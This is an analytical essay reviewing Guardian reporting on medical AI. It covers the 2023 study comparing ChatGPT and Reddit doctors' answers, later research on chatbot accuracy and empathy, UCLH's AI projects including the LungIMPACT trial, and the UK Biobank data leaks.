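The Guardian published the ChatGPT story on 28 April 2023, and Live Forever Club, a longevity website, credits it to Devlin. The story covered Ayers, Poliak and colleagues' *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), which appeared the same day in a leading American medical journal.

Patients had begun sending their doctors far more messages during the pandemic, and Ayers and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot could help with the replies. Privacy law kept them from giving ChatGPT real patients' messages, so they used a public Reddit forum where volunteer doctors, whose credentials the moderators have checked, answer medical questions.

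Researchers randomly selected 195 questions from October 2022, each with a doctor's answer, and pasted each one into a new ChatGPT session. Three health professionals from a panel of five then read each question with both answers, unlabelled and in random order. They chose the better answer and rated both for quality and empathy on five-point scales. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 judgements.

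| | ChatGPT | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer | 211 words | 52 words |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |

Ayers and colleagues admitted the paper's two serious weaknesses. All five panel members were also co-authors, and nobody separately checked the answers for accuracy or invented facts. The researchers concluded that AI might draft replies for doctors to edit, and that randomised trials should test whether this helps.

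UC San Diego was less restrained in its press release, headlined *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. The headline doesn't mention a forum or drafting. In the release, co-author Mark Dredze suggested that the technology could help "eliminate health disparities", which the study hadn't examined.

Devlin's article seems to have stayed closer to the paper. Live Forever Club summarised her article in one line as ChatGPT helping professionals to draft messages, "but caution advised". Newser's *ChatGPT's Bedside Manner Beats Human Docs in a Landslide* credits the Guardian with the finding that ChatGPT had a better bedside manner than "some" doctors. That wording is more cautious than the headlines Harvard Health collected a year later in *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?*, such as "ChatGPT Rated as Better Than Real Doctors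 for Empathy, Advice". Newser also wrote that ChatGPT had impressed patients. That is wrong, because no patient rated anything, but the error may be Newser's rather than Devlin's.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* gave reporters outside comment from eight academics, five of whom also commented on the extinction statement a month later.

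Several of them pointed to the length of the answers. Mirella Lapata of Edinburgh said that without controlling for length, nobody could be sure whether the panel had judged style or content. James Davenport of Bath said that length and style probably revealed which answer was ChatGPT's, even without labels.

Ayers and colleagues had tried to account for this by looking only at the doctors' longer answers. ChatGPT's share of the judgements fell to 71% against the longer half and to 62% against the longest quarter. But that quarter included doctors' answers as short as about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168, so this check still mostly compared short answers with long ones. It can't show what would happen at equal length.

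A longer answer can be better. When someone had splashed bleach in an eye, the doctor said to flush it and gave the number for poison control, while ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye, said to do so for at least 15 minutes, and listed the symptoms that needed urgent care. In other cases the panel seems to have rewarded tone. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's answer about a head injury, although they gave the doctor's answer a higher average score for quality (4.67 against 4.33).

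Davenport pointed to the case of a swallowed toothpick. The doctor wrote that it had probably reached the intestines, while ChatGPT wrote that a person without symptoms could safely assume it had passed through the digestive system. Davenport considered ChatGPT's answer less accurate, but all three judges preferred it in this case too.

The experts disagreed about whether the comparison was fair. Nello Cristianini thought it was, because the doctors and ChatGPT had the same question and no other information about the patient. Davenport objected that the doctors knew they were writing in public and made no attempt at empathy, while ChatGPT is designed for private conversation. The study was a fair test of whether doctors or ChatGPT write better forum answers, but it shows little about how kind doctors are to their own patients. Cristianini himself recalled that his father, a doctor, took calls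 at night from people who were frightened of dying and needed to hear his voice.

Tony Cohn called drafting a reasonable early use of the technology, but warned that people trust a machine too much when it is usually right. He suggested including deliberately wrong drafts to test whether doctors were still checking. His comment is the most useful of the eight because it addresses the use that Ayers and colleagues proposed.

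### What later studies found

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* replicated the empathy result with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's answers as more empathetic and of higher quality. This partly meets an objection from Mhairi Aitken, who had wanted to hear from patients as well as professionals, though the participants were reading other people's questions.

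The same researchers told participants whether a doctor or a chatbot had written each answer, but sometimes this information was false. Participants saw more empathy in answers they believed came from a doctor, regardless of who had written them. Chatbot answers presented as a doctor's got the highest ratings. A hospital that has AI draft its doctors' messages would be sending patients this same combination, and would have a reason not to tell them AI was involved.

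Newer models do even better against doctors on Reddit. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors scored answers in ten areas. More than 90% of the ratings for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable in nine areas, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the same level in seven. At least 45% of the ratings for the doctors' replies were unfavourable in nine areas. The models have clearly improved, but the doctors' scores also suggest that a volunteer's quick reply on Reddit is easy to beat.

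*Human vs. artificial intelligence* found the opposite for harder questions, which health professionals, mostly doctors, had asked about complicated drug treatment. ChatGPT's answers contained false information three to eight times as often as the physicians' did. The researchers concluded that a doctor would have to check ChatGPT's draft for mistakes, which could sometimes take longer than writing the reply. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but Cohn's warning would then matter more, because people are worse at spotting rare mistakes.

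The greatest doubt is about patients who use a chatbot without a doctor. In a column in BMJ Future Health (2026), Helen Salisbury notes that ChatGPT has scored more than 95% on the American medical licensing exam. But she cites a recent study in which chatbots reached the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases with real people, though they do much better with patients simulated by AI. Ayers and colleagues did not test back-and-forth conversations with real patients. The Reddit users had already described their problems, in 180 words on average, and ChatGPT answered each of them once.

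The evidence since 2023 supports the narrow finding that people like chatbots' answers. It is mixed on using chatbots to draft text for doctors and discouraging on using them to diagnose patients through conversation.

### What the hospitals promised

Devlin was covering AI in hospitals well before ChatGPT. In May 2018 the Guardian reported that University College London Hospitals (UCLH), part of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), would work with the Alan Turing Institute to use AI for some of the tasks done by doctors and nurses. Copies of the article on other websites carry her name.

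Radiology Business' *Hospitals in London to start using AI for tasks* describes the plan as a three-year partnership. AI would examine CT scans of heavy smokers, make the emergency department more efficient and predict which patients would miss appointments. The article also includes an assurance that "machines will never replace doctors".

UCLH planned to start with the emergency department, according to Digital Health, a trade publication. The hospital was missing the NHS target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Its chief executive, Marcel Levi, blamed problems elsewhere, such as the flow of patients through the hospital, rather than the staff. If he was right, software that sorted patients faster on arrival could have only a limited effect, because patients would still have to wait for the next stage of their care.

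Devlin returned to missed appointments in 2019. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *AI and Healthcare* (2020), a briefing for members of parliament, credits her with "Hospital develops AI to identify patients likely to skip appointments". Systems of this kind learn patterns from appointments that patients kept or missed and apply them to new bookings. The hospital can then send reminders to the patients most likely to forget. This use of AI is modest, but it is safe because a wrong prediction may result in no more than an unnecessary message.

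According to the same briefing, the NHS was still not using AI widely by the end of 2020, and most products were still in research or development. Few studies had compared AI with clinicians in real clinics. To show why such studies matter, the briefing cites a Google system for detecting eye disease that matched human specialists during development but did badly in several hospitals in Thailand, where the scans were of poorer quality than those it had learned from.

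UCLH later led a much stricter test, the LungIMPACT trial, which it calls the largest randomised trial of its kind (UCLH, 2026). The trial ran in five NHS trusts and used AI to read thousands of chest X-rays, according to Nottingham University Hospitals' *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis, says research study*. AI flagged abnormal X-rays so that radiologists could look at them first. The radiologists reported sooner, but the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly.

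The trial changed only the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, not the rest of the patient's route to a diagnosis. Levi had described much the same problem in the emergency department, where speeding up one step helps little if the delay is somewhere else. The trial doesn't directly test the 2018 plan, which was for CT scans of smokers. AI might also achieve more if hospitals shortened the later waits.

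Ministers are more confident. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* announces £20 million to take lung cancer AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029. It describes the technology as proven and says more than four million patients have had a faster "diagnosis or all-clear". Only a small fraction of them can have had lung cancer, so nearly all must have had an all-clear. That spares people some worry, but the benefit that might save lives is a quicker cancer diagnosis, which the trial didn't find.

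### UK Biobank

In *More private health records of UK Biobank volunteers appear on Chinese website* (2026), the second of her two April reports on UK Biobank, Devlin wrote that the British government was working with Chinese officials to remove further listings from Alibaba, an online marketplace. Both reports were about data security, not AI.

Others made the connection with AI after an earlier investigation that Devlin published with two colleagues, Burgis and Hoyland, on 14 March. Rocher and Morley summarise its findings in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*. Researchers had repeatedly and accidentally posted Biobank data on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, and UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal notices to get it removed. One file held hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people. The reporters identified one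 volunteer from just two easily known facts.

UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, assured volunteers that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified". His assurance covered only known cases, while the reporters had tested whether someone could be identified.

Rocher and Morley argue that such leaks threaten the government's plan to make the NHS the most "AI-enabled" health system in the world, which depends on patients sharing their records. In 2016 a planned central database of family doctors' records collapsed after 1.5 million people opted out of sharing their data beyond their own care. About 5.6% of people in England opt out today.

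That still leaves many records, so the more serious concern is which patients are missing. Rocher and Morley say minority ethnic groups are among the least willing to share their data, and a system trained on few patients like them is more likely to fail them. Developers might also give up on British data, leaving the NHS to rely on AI trained on patients abroad. Both are predictions, and Rocher and Morley offer no evidence that the 2026 leaks have made anyone opt out yet.
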